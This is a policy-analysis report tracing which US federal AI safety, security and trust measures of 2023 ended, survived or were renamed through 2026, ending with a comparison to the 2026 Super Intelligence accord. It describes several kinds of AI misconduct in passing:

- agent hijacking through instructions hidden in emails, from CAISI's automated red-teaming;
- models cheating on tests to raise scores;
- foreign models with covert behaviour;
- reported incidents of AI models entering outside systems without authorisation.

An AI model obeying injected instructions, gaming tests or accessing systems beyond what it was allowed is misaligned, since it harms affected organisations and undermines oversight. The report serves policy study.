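1. **The theft.** The measures that apply are limits on who can reach the weights and a programme for detecting insider threats. Both tests file them under security. This is the company's best chance to prevent the fraud, because afterwards it no longer controls the copy.

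2. **Removing the safeguards.** The buyer does this by fine-tuning the copy. Only earlier work by the company can help, such as red-teaming to see whether the refusals survive fine-tuning, or research on making models harder to misuse. An official could file this work under security, because it resists a deliberate attack on the model, or under safety, because the refusals exist to protect the public.

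3. **The phone calls.** Watermarking might help a phone company or a bank to recognise the voice as artificial. If the developer's servers normally add the mark after the model has produced the sound, the buyer's copy will not add it. A mark built into the model itself has a better chance of surviving, although the buyer may be able to train it away. Watermarking had moved from trust to safety and security during 2023, and fraud can also count as security alone: in a letter to a parliamentary committee about the British institute's new name, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), listed it among AI risks "with security implications".

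4. **The warning.** Once the company discovers the theft, it can tell other companies and the government what the stolen model can do. In July 2023 this kind of information sharing was a safety measure, but here the information is about a crime.

Under the intent test, the case is a security matter throughout, because the employee and the buyer both act deliberately. Under the protection test, it starts as a security matter and ends as a safety one, because the model is at risk first and the pensioners' savings last. Qi and colleagues describe the same sequence in general terms, where an attacker defeats a security measure and the harm that follows is the kind that safety work aims to prevent. A government that cared only about safety would therefore still have to guard the weights.

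The distinction could also affect who is liable for harm. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that an American court could hold a company liable for harm from a model with no safeguards. If the company had followed best practice and users broke the safeguards, the court might find that the company did not cause the harm. That defence would presumably be stronger if the model's weights had been stolen, unless the company had guarded them carelessly.

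### The case for and against broad words

Broad words let people support the same text for different reasons. An official worried about weapons, a company worried about theft and a campaigner worried about bias could each find their concern in "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Outside researchers could welcome the 2023 commitments as a start while considering them insufficient, as Scharre and colleagues did. Even Lin and colleagues, who want sharper definitions for research, accept that a broad meaning of "AI safety" can be useful in public debate and high-level policy.

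A broad remit also lets officials study a problem without first arguing about which category it belongs to. The British institute's founding document stated that both safety and security were in scope, so its staff could examine both stolen model weights and self-replicating models.

The drawback is that people can agree to a text without agreeing on what it requires. In a hypothetical example from Qi and colleagues, academics campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming that these include security, but policymakers use the word more narrowly and write rules that leave security out. Something like this happened with medical devices in the United States. Manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022.

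The risk is greater in translation because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security, *anquan* in Chinese and *bezopasnost* in Russian. Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security.

Vague words also make compliance hard to check. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of tests) for the security and safety of AI agents. They found that 61% gave the agent no rules and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds that borrowing established safety and security terms without the rigour behind them can create a false sense of assurance.

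These criticisms apply more to vague duties than to vague headings. Hong and colleagues found few clear rules, but one of them bars an airline's agent from helping once a customer has flown any part of the trip. An engineer can enforce that rule without deciding whether it is about safety or security. Likewise, a different heading would not change the meaning of the 2023 promise to limit access to weights to employees who need it, or make the promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks less vague. Defining the three words in 2023 would have done little to make the weaker promises enforceable, though it might have made clearer what a government would give up by dropping one of the words.

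### Which measures need the word "safety"

Measures against harm that involves no hostile person depend most on the safety label. Among the five, these are red-teaming for self-replication and the part of a bounty programme that rewards reports of ordinary malfunctions. Officials can sometimes justify such work as security, as the British government did for risks from models themselves, but they have to argue that the harm could be grave enough to threaten the country. That argument is plausible for a model that escapes human control and much weaker for a chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong. Tests for bias are even harder to justify as security. When the UK government announced the institute's new name, it said the institute would not focus on bias.

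Officials can justify red-teaming for biological weapons, bounties for jailbreaks and watermarking against fraud as either safety or security measures, since each protects the public from someone who means harm. They can justify protecting model weights on security grounds alone, although the example of the stolen model shows that safety is also a reason to do it.

Public reporting belongs under trust rather than safety or security. A government could learn about a model's dangers from confidential reports, as the 2023 order required, so the main reason to publish them is to let the public check for itself. Only the trust heading clearly covered that purpose.

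## Which measures ended, survived or were renamed after January 2025?

Trump cancelled the entire 2023 order, but not every measure under it ended. AI companies no longer had to report to the Commerce Department, and the Department of Homeland Security closed its AI advisory board. The government kept testing advanced models through a renamed office. Screening of synthetic DNA orders, a safeguard against biological weapons, stalled while officials were supposed to be replacing it.

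### The revocation and the reviews

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which covers 78 actions of the previous administration. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the AI order as a single entry, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions relating to the West Bank. Trump gave no reason specific to AI and did not separate the AI order's safety measures from its security measures.

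Revoking an order cancels the president's instructions but does not undo what agencies have already done. A guideline NIST has published, for example, stays in place until NIST withdraws it. Trump therefore also ordered two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked actions, and the National Security Advisor to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term.

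Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which deals only with AI. The order (Federal Register, 2025) required three White House advisers to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" under the 2023 order and identify any that conflicted with a new national policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. If that took time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

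The new policy was to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agencies could easily justify measures against cyberattacks on national security grounds, but they had to justify measures against accidents by the vaguer goal of "human flourishing". The order required agencies to act only on measures that were inconsistent with the policy or an obstacle to it. It did not tell them to stop safety work, and it did not require the reviewers to publish their findings.

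Trump was more direct about the subjects previously covered by "trustworthy". He called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and in Order 14148 he told every agency to end programmes based on what he called "radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The 2023 order's work on discrimination therefore lost its legal basis, and much of its purpose now conflicted with a direct instruction to agencies.

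The companies' voluntary commitments are not among the 78 revoked actions. Trump also kept the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, confirming this in a letter to Congress in March 2025. Biden had relied on that emergency for his planned rules on foreign customers of cloud companies. The government kept the power to make such rules after the 2023 instruction to use it ended.

### Company reports and model weights

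Commerce was still turning the reporting duty into a regular regulation when Biden left office. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, had published the proposed rule in September 2024 as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, including their plans for the next six months. The proposal kept the order's computing thresholds but raised the minimum network speed for covered clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some slower clusters.

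BIS wanted the information to check that AI met high standards of "safety and reliability", could withstand cyberattacks, and carried little risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or others. The first is a safety reason and the other two are security reasons.

There is no public sign that Commerce finalised the rule or formally withdrew it. The instruction behind the rule no longer exists, so the measure has ended in practice. The Defense Production Act is still law, and a future administration could presumably try again. Until then, the government has no general right under this scheme to see companies' red-teaming results or their reports on how they protect model weights. Those reports were the only compulsory check on weight protection, the clearest security measure of 2023.

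The Trump administration also decided not to enforce a newer rule on model weights. BIS had published a framework for exports of advanced AI chips in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it contained the first US export restrictions on model weights, which applied to models above a computing threshold. Companies had to comply with most of the framework by 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. The administration later drafted another export rule but withdrew it on 13 March 2026, before publication.

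The export framework was separate from the 2023 order, but its end suggests that officials did not decide what to keep on security grounds alone. They had a strong security reason to keep its rule against sending model weights to adversaries, but their objections to the framework as a whole evidently mattered more.

### The Homeland Security board

The Department of Homeland Security closed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in two steps. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. In March the department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board by name.

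DHS appears to have abolished the board as part of broader cuts rather than out of hostility to AI safety. It acted under an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and, in the same notice, abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council and the Cyber Investigations Advisory Board. Huffman's January memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and also removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, as SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported.

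Some senators objected on security grounds. In a letter to the new secretary, Kristi Noem, released through the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), the writer accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but warned that the dismissals would interrupt "important national security work". The AI board's task was to advise on security, resilience and incident response, so it belongs among the security measures that ended, even though "safety" comes before "security" in its name.

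### Screening DNA orders

Biden's instruction on synthetic DNA had produced a finished policy, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published on 29 April 2024. It set out how suppliers should screen their orders. Biden had required recipients of federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that complied.

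The funding condition was the new part. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) explains that the government had issued guidance on screening since 2010 and industry had turned it into standards, but both were voluntary until the 2023 order.

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in early August without a new version. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, left a notice on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* promising an update once the new framework was available. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether one existed yet.

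*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the 2025 order as having countermanded the screening requirement, and calls the path forward uncertain. The order called for a replacement rather than abandoning the policy, and suppliers can still screen voluntarily. But the compulsory part stalled for longer than almost anything else in the 2023 order, even though the new administration had named biosecurity as a priority and screening, which is aimed at hostile customers, would count as security under most definitions.

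### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute looked close to collapse in February 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easier to dismiss, expected to lose their jobs, and it described the institute as "gutted" by the cuts. Fortune (2025) noted that the cuts were hard to square with the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. At his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI.

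The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and stay within NIST. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", yet he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

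The statement gives CAISI six groups of tasks. It was to:

- write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security
- assess American and foreign AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors
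- coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology

CAISI was to focus its national security tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Commerce did not define "demonstrable", but it most naturally means that a tester should be able to show the danger in an existing model, which would give more speculative risks lower priority. Biden's order had given three examples of serious risk from a dual-use foundation model: weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Lutnick's list has counterparts to only the first two.

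The list is open-ended, though, and CAISI's work has gone beyond it. For example, a testing taskforce under CAISI covers nuclear weapons, which the list leaves out. The task on foreign systems also includes "covert, malicious behavior", so CAISI has to be able to detect foreign models that hide what they are doing.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which welcomed the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description is fair for the testing but much less so for the work against foreign regulation. In 2026 NIST renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's web page of that title lists nearly the same duties and still uses the phrase "demonstrable risks".

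### What CAISI did

Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March 2026 are the best public record of CAISI's first months. CAISI had agreements that gave it access to companies' models before and after release. The companies waived their terms of service so that CAISI staff could try to jailbreak the models, and CAISI confidentially shared the results to help the companies improve their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to similar access in 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute.

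CAISI tested AI models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities and general skills such as programming and mathematics. It also evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Another project dealt with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, for example, so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. Staff built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They published the first results in January 2025, so this project began under the old name.

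CAISI later automated the attacks with a system that generates many attempts, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. It measures a model's resistance by how much of this effort it takes to break the model. Ordinary security benchmarks often make models look stronger than they are because they use a fixed list of questions, while real attackers adapt. NIST reported that Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones.

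Red-teaming, the first safety promise of July 2023, continued with a narrower range of subjects. The slides describe no CAISI tests of American models for bias or discrimination, which had also been on the White House's list.

CAISI studied how AI agents try to cheat on standard tests to get higher scores. This is hard to justify as security in the usual sense, because the problem is the model's own unwanted behaviour rather than an outside attack. NIST nevertheless presented the research under the heading "Securing AI Agent Systems". A safety measure thus survived under a security name, although one project is weak evidence of how much similar work CAISI did or dropped.

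### Money and staff

Congress supported the renamed centre, CAISI. The spending agreement of January 2026 set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST could have given the centre less than $10 million. The House passed the bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* records that Trump signed it on 23 January.

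CAISI could also draw on a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that this brought CAISI's budget for the 2026 financial year to about $15 million. The loan predates the renaming, and its stated purposes included testing models for dual-use capabilities, so some of the old institute's money continued to fund the same kind of work.

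IFP estimated that a basic version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that carrying out all the relevant tasks the Trump administration had given it would cost up to $84 million. IFP was arguing for a larger budget, but its comparison with Britain also supports one. The British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's figure for the basic version.

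NIST's main research account grew by $392 million in 2026, but $405.3 million of the new total was for outside projects that members of Congress had picked. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026).

No official headcount for CAISI is public, so it's unclear how much damage the February 2025 cuts did. The office kept at least some of its safety specialists. In 2026, Transformer still described Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety.

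### Did NIST tell its partners to drop "AI safety"?

In March 2025 several outlets reported that NIST had told outside scientists to remove certain terms from their objectives. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* lists them as "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The instruction was in a revised research agreement for members of the AI Safety Institute's consortium, the group of companies, universities and nonprofits that work with NIST on testing and standards. The story began with WIRED, so the later reports are not independent confirmation.

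In its original call for consortium members, NIST sought partners who would support "safe and trustworthy AI", and listed "responsible AI" among the kinds of expertise they could offer. When NIST reopened the consortium in 2026, it had dropped "Safety" from the group's name. The consortium's new aims were measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". NIST said much of the consortium's previous work would continue.

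The vocabulary clearly changed in the direction the reports described, though only the revised agreement could confirm the exact wording. The effect on research is less certain. A scientist can keep testing whether a model fails dangerously without calling the work AI safety. Work on fairness was in a weaker position because the White House had objected to the subject as well as the term. Some of the 2023 vocabulary also remained in use. In March 2026, NIST's information technology laboratory still aimed to transform how people measure AI "trustworthiness".

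### The AI Action Plan

Order 14179 set a 180-day deadline for a plan, and the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST. According to a note in AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan applies mainly to government and not to private companies. IFP added that even for agencies the plan uses "should" and not "shall", so it is weaker than Biden's deadlines.

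On frontier models, the White House recommended that officials "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations". It also wanted better methods of measuring AI, guidelines to help agencies run their own tests, and published assessments of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *What to Know About America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described the aim as countering "novel security risks" such as sophisticated cyber threats. CAISI received seventeen tasks, according to the centre's recruitment page, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

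Testing stayed voluntary. As Transformer put it, nobody at the frontier AI companies, or elsewhere in the federal government, was legally required to listen to CAISI. The largest difference from the 2023 order is that officials in 2025, who wanted much the same information about weapons and cyber risks, needed companies' consent to get it.

The tasks also allowed for some safety research. IFP's costing includes collaboration on interpretability and on AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it tries to. IFP thought a centre with a basic budget would be too small to join the government's main research programme in these areas.

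The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, which had defined trustworthy AI in January 2023, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The recommendation does not mention the framework's sections on safety. It is obviously aimed at the characteristic that NIST called fairness, with harmful bias managed, which the July 2023 commitments had placed under trust. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

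### Guidance on testing and misuse

NIST continued to write guidance on testing AI. Its draft AI 800-2 explains how to run automated tests that produce valid results others can reproduce. Two related publications cover the statistics of testing and the monitoring of AI systems after release. The 2023 order's principle on safety and security had included such monitoring, which is useful against both accidents and attacks.

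It is unclear what happened to AI 800-1, an earlier document in the series, which the AI Safety Institute had drafted on managing the risk that people misuse dual-use foundation models. NIST listed the next three documents in its March 2026 slides but left this one out. That does not mean NIST had withdrawn the draft, but there is no sign that it had made it a priority either. Misuse by hostile people is a security problem, so this is another case where the newer emphasis on security did not obviously help a draft from the earlier period.

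NIST was also preparing guidelines on securing AI agents and on preventing distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs. For data centres, it planned a workshop and a study of gaps in existing standards, followed by a basic security standard with stricter options. The standard was still only planned in March 2026, but it could eventually protect model weights better than the 2023 reports would have, since Biden never set a minimum level of protection.

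Some of the cybersecurity guidance deals with ordinary malfunctions. NIST's planned profile on AI and cybersecurity lists challenges for organisations that use AI, including stolen access and poisoned supply chains, but also "unexpected or inaccurate results" and model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. A hospital whose diagnostic software had drifted would have a safety problem covered by cybersecurity guidance.

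### Labels and deepfakes

Biden's plan for labelling AI content ended before its last step, the budget office's instructions to agencies, fell due in June 2025.

Work on detecting deepfakes continued, with the aim of giving courts evidence they can rely on. The Action Plan recommended turning NIST's Guardians of Forensic Evidence programme into a formal guideline for judging deepfakes, with a voluntary benchmark for the tools that detect them. NIST was consulting forensic experts from the Secret Service in early 2026 and planned to release a first set of test data and tools in September.

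This is narrower than the original measure, because a forensic examiner looks at one recording after someone has challenged it, whereas a watermark lets any viewer see that a picture came from AI. NIST has kept some interest in the broader problem. Policy Risk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among the consortium's areas of work in 2026.

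### Agencies' own AI

The rules for the government's own use of AI survived with changes. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise Biden's two memoranda, and by July 2025 OMB had replaced them with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 is titled "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust", so the title of a current policy still includes "trust", the root of "trustworthy" in the 2023 formula.

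With limited exceptions, agencies must still publish a list of their AI uses every year. They must also report any waivers they have granted from the requirements of memorandum M-25-21. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) bases these duties on M-25-21, an act of Congress, and Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI. Revoking Biden's order could not remove the act or the 2020 order.

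### The 2024 memorandum

The National Security Advisor had 45 days from 20 January 2025 to review Biden's national security memoranda, including the one on AI, and recommend which ones Trump should rescind. The administration has not made public what it decided about the AI memorandum, and some of its contents may be classified.

At least one product of the memorandum grew, a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024 with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* described it as carrying out the memorandum's approach to "AI safety". Its subjects ranged from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure. CAISI took over as chair, and by May 2026 the taskforce had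 members from more than ten agencies.

### The measures in March 2026

| Measure | 2023 heading | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' eight voluntary promises | Safety, security and trust | Continued; never revoked |
| Reports on red-teaming results | Safety in July, safety and security in October | Ended; Commerce never finalised its rule |
| Reports on protecting model weights | Security in July, safety and security in October | Ended; a voluntary data-centre standard is planned |
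| Government testing of advanced models | Safety in July, safety and security in October | Continued under another name, with a focus on national security |
| NIST guidance on testing | Safety and security | Continued |
| NIST guidance on misuse | Safety and security | Unclear |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Safety and security | Ended |
| Screening of DNA orders | Safety and security | Stalled; replacement overdue since August 2025 |
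| Labelling of AI content | Trust in July, safety and security in October | Guidance for agencies ended; deepfake detection continued |
| Work on bias and discrimination | Trust in July, civil rights in October | The order's instructions ended; changes to NIST's framework pending |
| Rules for agencies' own AI | The government's own use of AI | Continued under another name |
| National Security Memorandum of 2024 | Safety and security | Outcome of review not public; its testing taskforce continued |

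## How do the federal AI commitments of 2026 compare with those of 2023?

AI companies promised the White House less in 2026 than in 2023 about what they would protect, label and publish, but more about who would check their work. The 2026 accord repeats none of the eight 2023 promises in full, but it adds an outside auditor and a committee of board members to read the auditor's reports. An executive order in June had already asked companies to show the government their most capable models early.

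### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but withheld it from the public, saying it posed too great a threat to cybersecurity. The blog binarybreakaway, in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), traced Trump's June executive order on AI to that decision. Trump had planned to sign an order in May but postponed the ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). On 2 June he signed a revised version, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Of the words "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" in the title of Biden's 2023 order, only "secure" has a counterpart in Trump's title.

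Trump described the general aim of his 2026 executive order as "encouraging AI innovation and accelerating responsible AI adoption across government and industry", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). He justified federal action by "national security considerations", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Early access is meant "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", as quoted in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

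Under the scheme, the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, and its director consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners get the model before everyone else so they can find and fix weaknesses in important software.

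News reports, including PBS's, generally described the 30 days as the month before public release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the 30 days come before release to the partners, which could happen earlier than public release. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reported that some in the industry had wanted 14. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

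Companies can decline to take part. Both the draft and the final order rule out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported, though some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and wrote on social media that such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

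The scheme in Trump's order only loosely resembles the mandatory requirement he revoked, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described it as closely mirroring that requirement. Biden's order required companies to report their test results but gave the government no right to examine a model before release. Under Trump's order, the government asks companies for the model itself, but they can refuse.

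CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, already had access to some companies' unreleased models before the June order, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier models before release. The order added a common procedure and gave the NSA a leading role.

The two presidents also used different criteria to decide which models to cover. Biden used the amount of computing used in training. Trump's order relies on tests of what a model can do, which addresses Stanford HAI's objection that computing is a poor guide to danger. But the benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot check it, and a developer may need to ask the government whether its own model is covered.

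### The accord of September 2026

By September, three of the companies that would sign the accord had disclosed that their models had reached computer systems outside their tests. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The best known was OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Some AI executives had also begun calling for slower development.

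On 29 September Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House. Afterwards he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text with a page of signatures. "Super Intelligence" was his new official name for AI in general. Six executives signed it with him: Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. The White House's December statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX.

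The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted at length, begins by making every company responsible for developing its technology "safely and in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". It then sets out four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** Companies track the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, both while training them and once they are in use. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Companies also make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
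2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses the same things.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

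Alignment means, roughly, that a model pursues the goals its developer intended. The wording on unintended access clearly refers to the summer's incidents, in which the models caused damage without an outsider directing them. Such an incident is a safety failure for the developer and a security breach for the company whose systems the model entered.

The first layer is otherwise close to 2025 policy. Its three named areas match those that Commerce gave CAISI in June 2025. Commerce had left out the evasion of human control, but the accord covers much of that subject under alignment and unintended access.

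The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They committed to the controls whether or not a law required them, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

### The task force and the December deadlines

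The accord contained no dates. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

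The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was to build a system through which companies would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

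On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening. Stan, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), lists them:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to monitor "model safety" | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
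| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have independent directors meet to review compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. By the end of December, companies must also publish a process for implementing controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. The report describes the board meeting as a requirement, but Stan's list, which follows the White House statement, describes it only as an aim.

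Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does, in that anyone can ask a company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, while the 2023 commitments contained no deadlines. But the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work, and each company writes its own minimum standards. The auditors are also due a month before those standards, so at first they may have little to measure a company against.

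### The 2023 promises and their counterparts

| Promise in 2023 | Heading in 2023 | Counterpart in the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Safety | Partial: monitoring of capabilities, and an outside check of the controls |
| Sharing information on risks | Safety | Partial: regular meetings on standards |
| Protecting model weights | Security | None |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Security | None |
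| Watermarking and provenance | Trust | None |
| Public reports on models | Trust | None |
| Research on bias, privacy and other societal risks | Trust | None |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | Trust | None |

Only the two safety promises from 2023 have counterparts in the 2026 accord, and neither is an exact match. Red-teamers attack a model to see what it can do, whereas the accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. An auditor could confirm, for example, that an alarm goes off when a model tries to reach the internet from a test environment, without learning whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. The accord allows a company to hire an evaluator who also tests the model, but does not require it.

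In other respects the accord goes further than the 2023 text. The earlier testing promise covered only major public releases, whereas the accord requires monitoring from training onwards. Findings must also go to directors, and the company must fix the problems. The companies had promised neither in 2023. Outside audits would also be a change, since no company in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations for its flagship model. However, the accord does not require a company to hold back a model until it has fixed the problems.

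Information sharing has partly moved from the accord to other government measures. The accord provides only for meetings on standards, while the task force's reporting system and the June order cover what the government learns.

The text, as Webindia123 reported it, does not mention model weights, watermarking, public reports, bias or privacy, either in the four layers or elsewhere. Controls against cyber threats might include guarding the weights, but the companies did not promise this. The closest provision in 2026 is in the June order, which makes early access subject to protections against cyberattack and insider risk. Those protections cover a model that a company has shared with the government, and would not stop an employee from copying it off the company's own servers.

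So far, the public gets mainly plans from the accord. Each company is to announce a roadmap by the end of December and publish its process for preventing unintended access, but auditors report to the board. The 2023 promise on public reporting went further because it covered test results.

Trust is therefore the least preserved of the three original headings. None of its four promises, which made up half of the 2023 total, has a counterpart. The two security promises have none either, but the accord still addresses security through its references to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and security is the main subject of the June order. Neither document has a comparable provision on deepfakes, discrimination or privacy.

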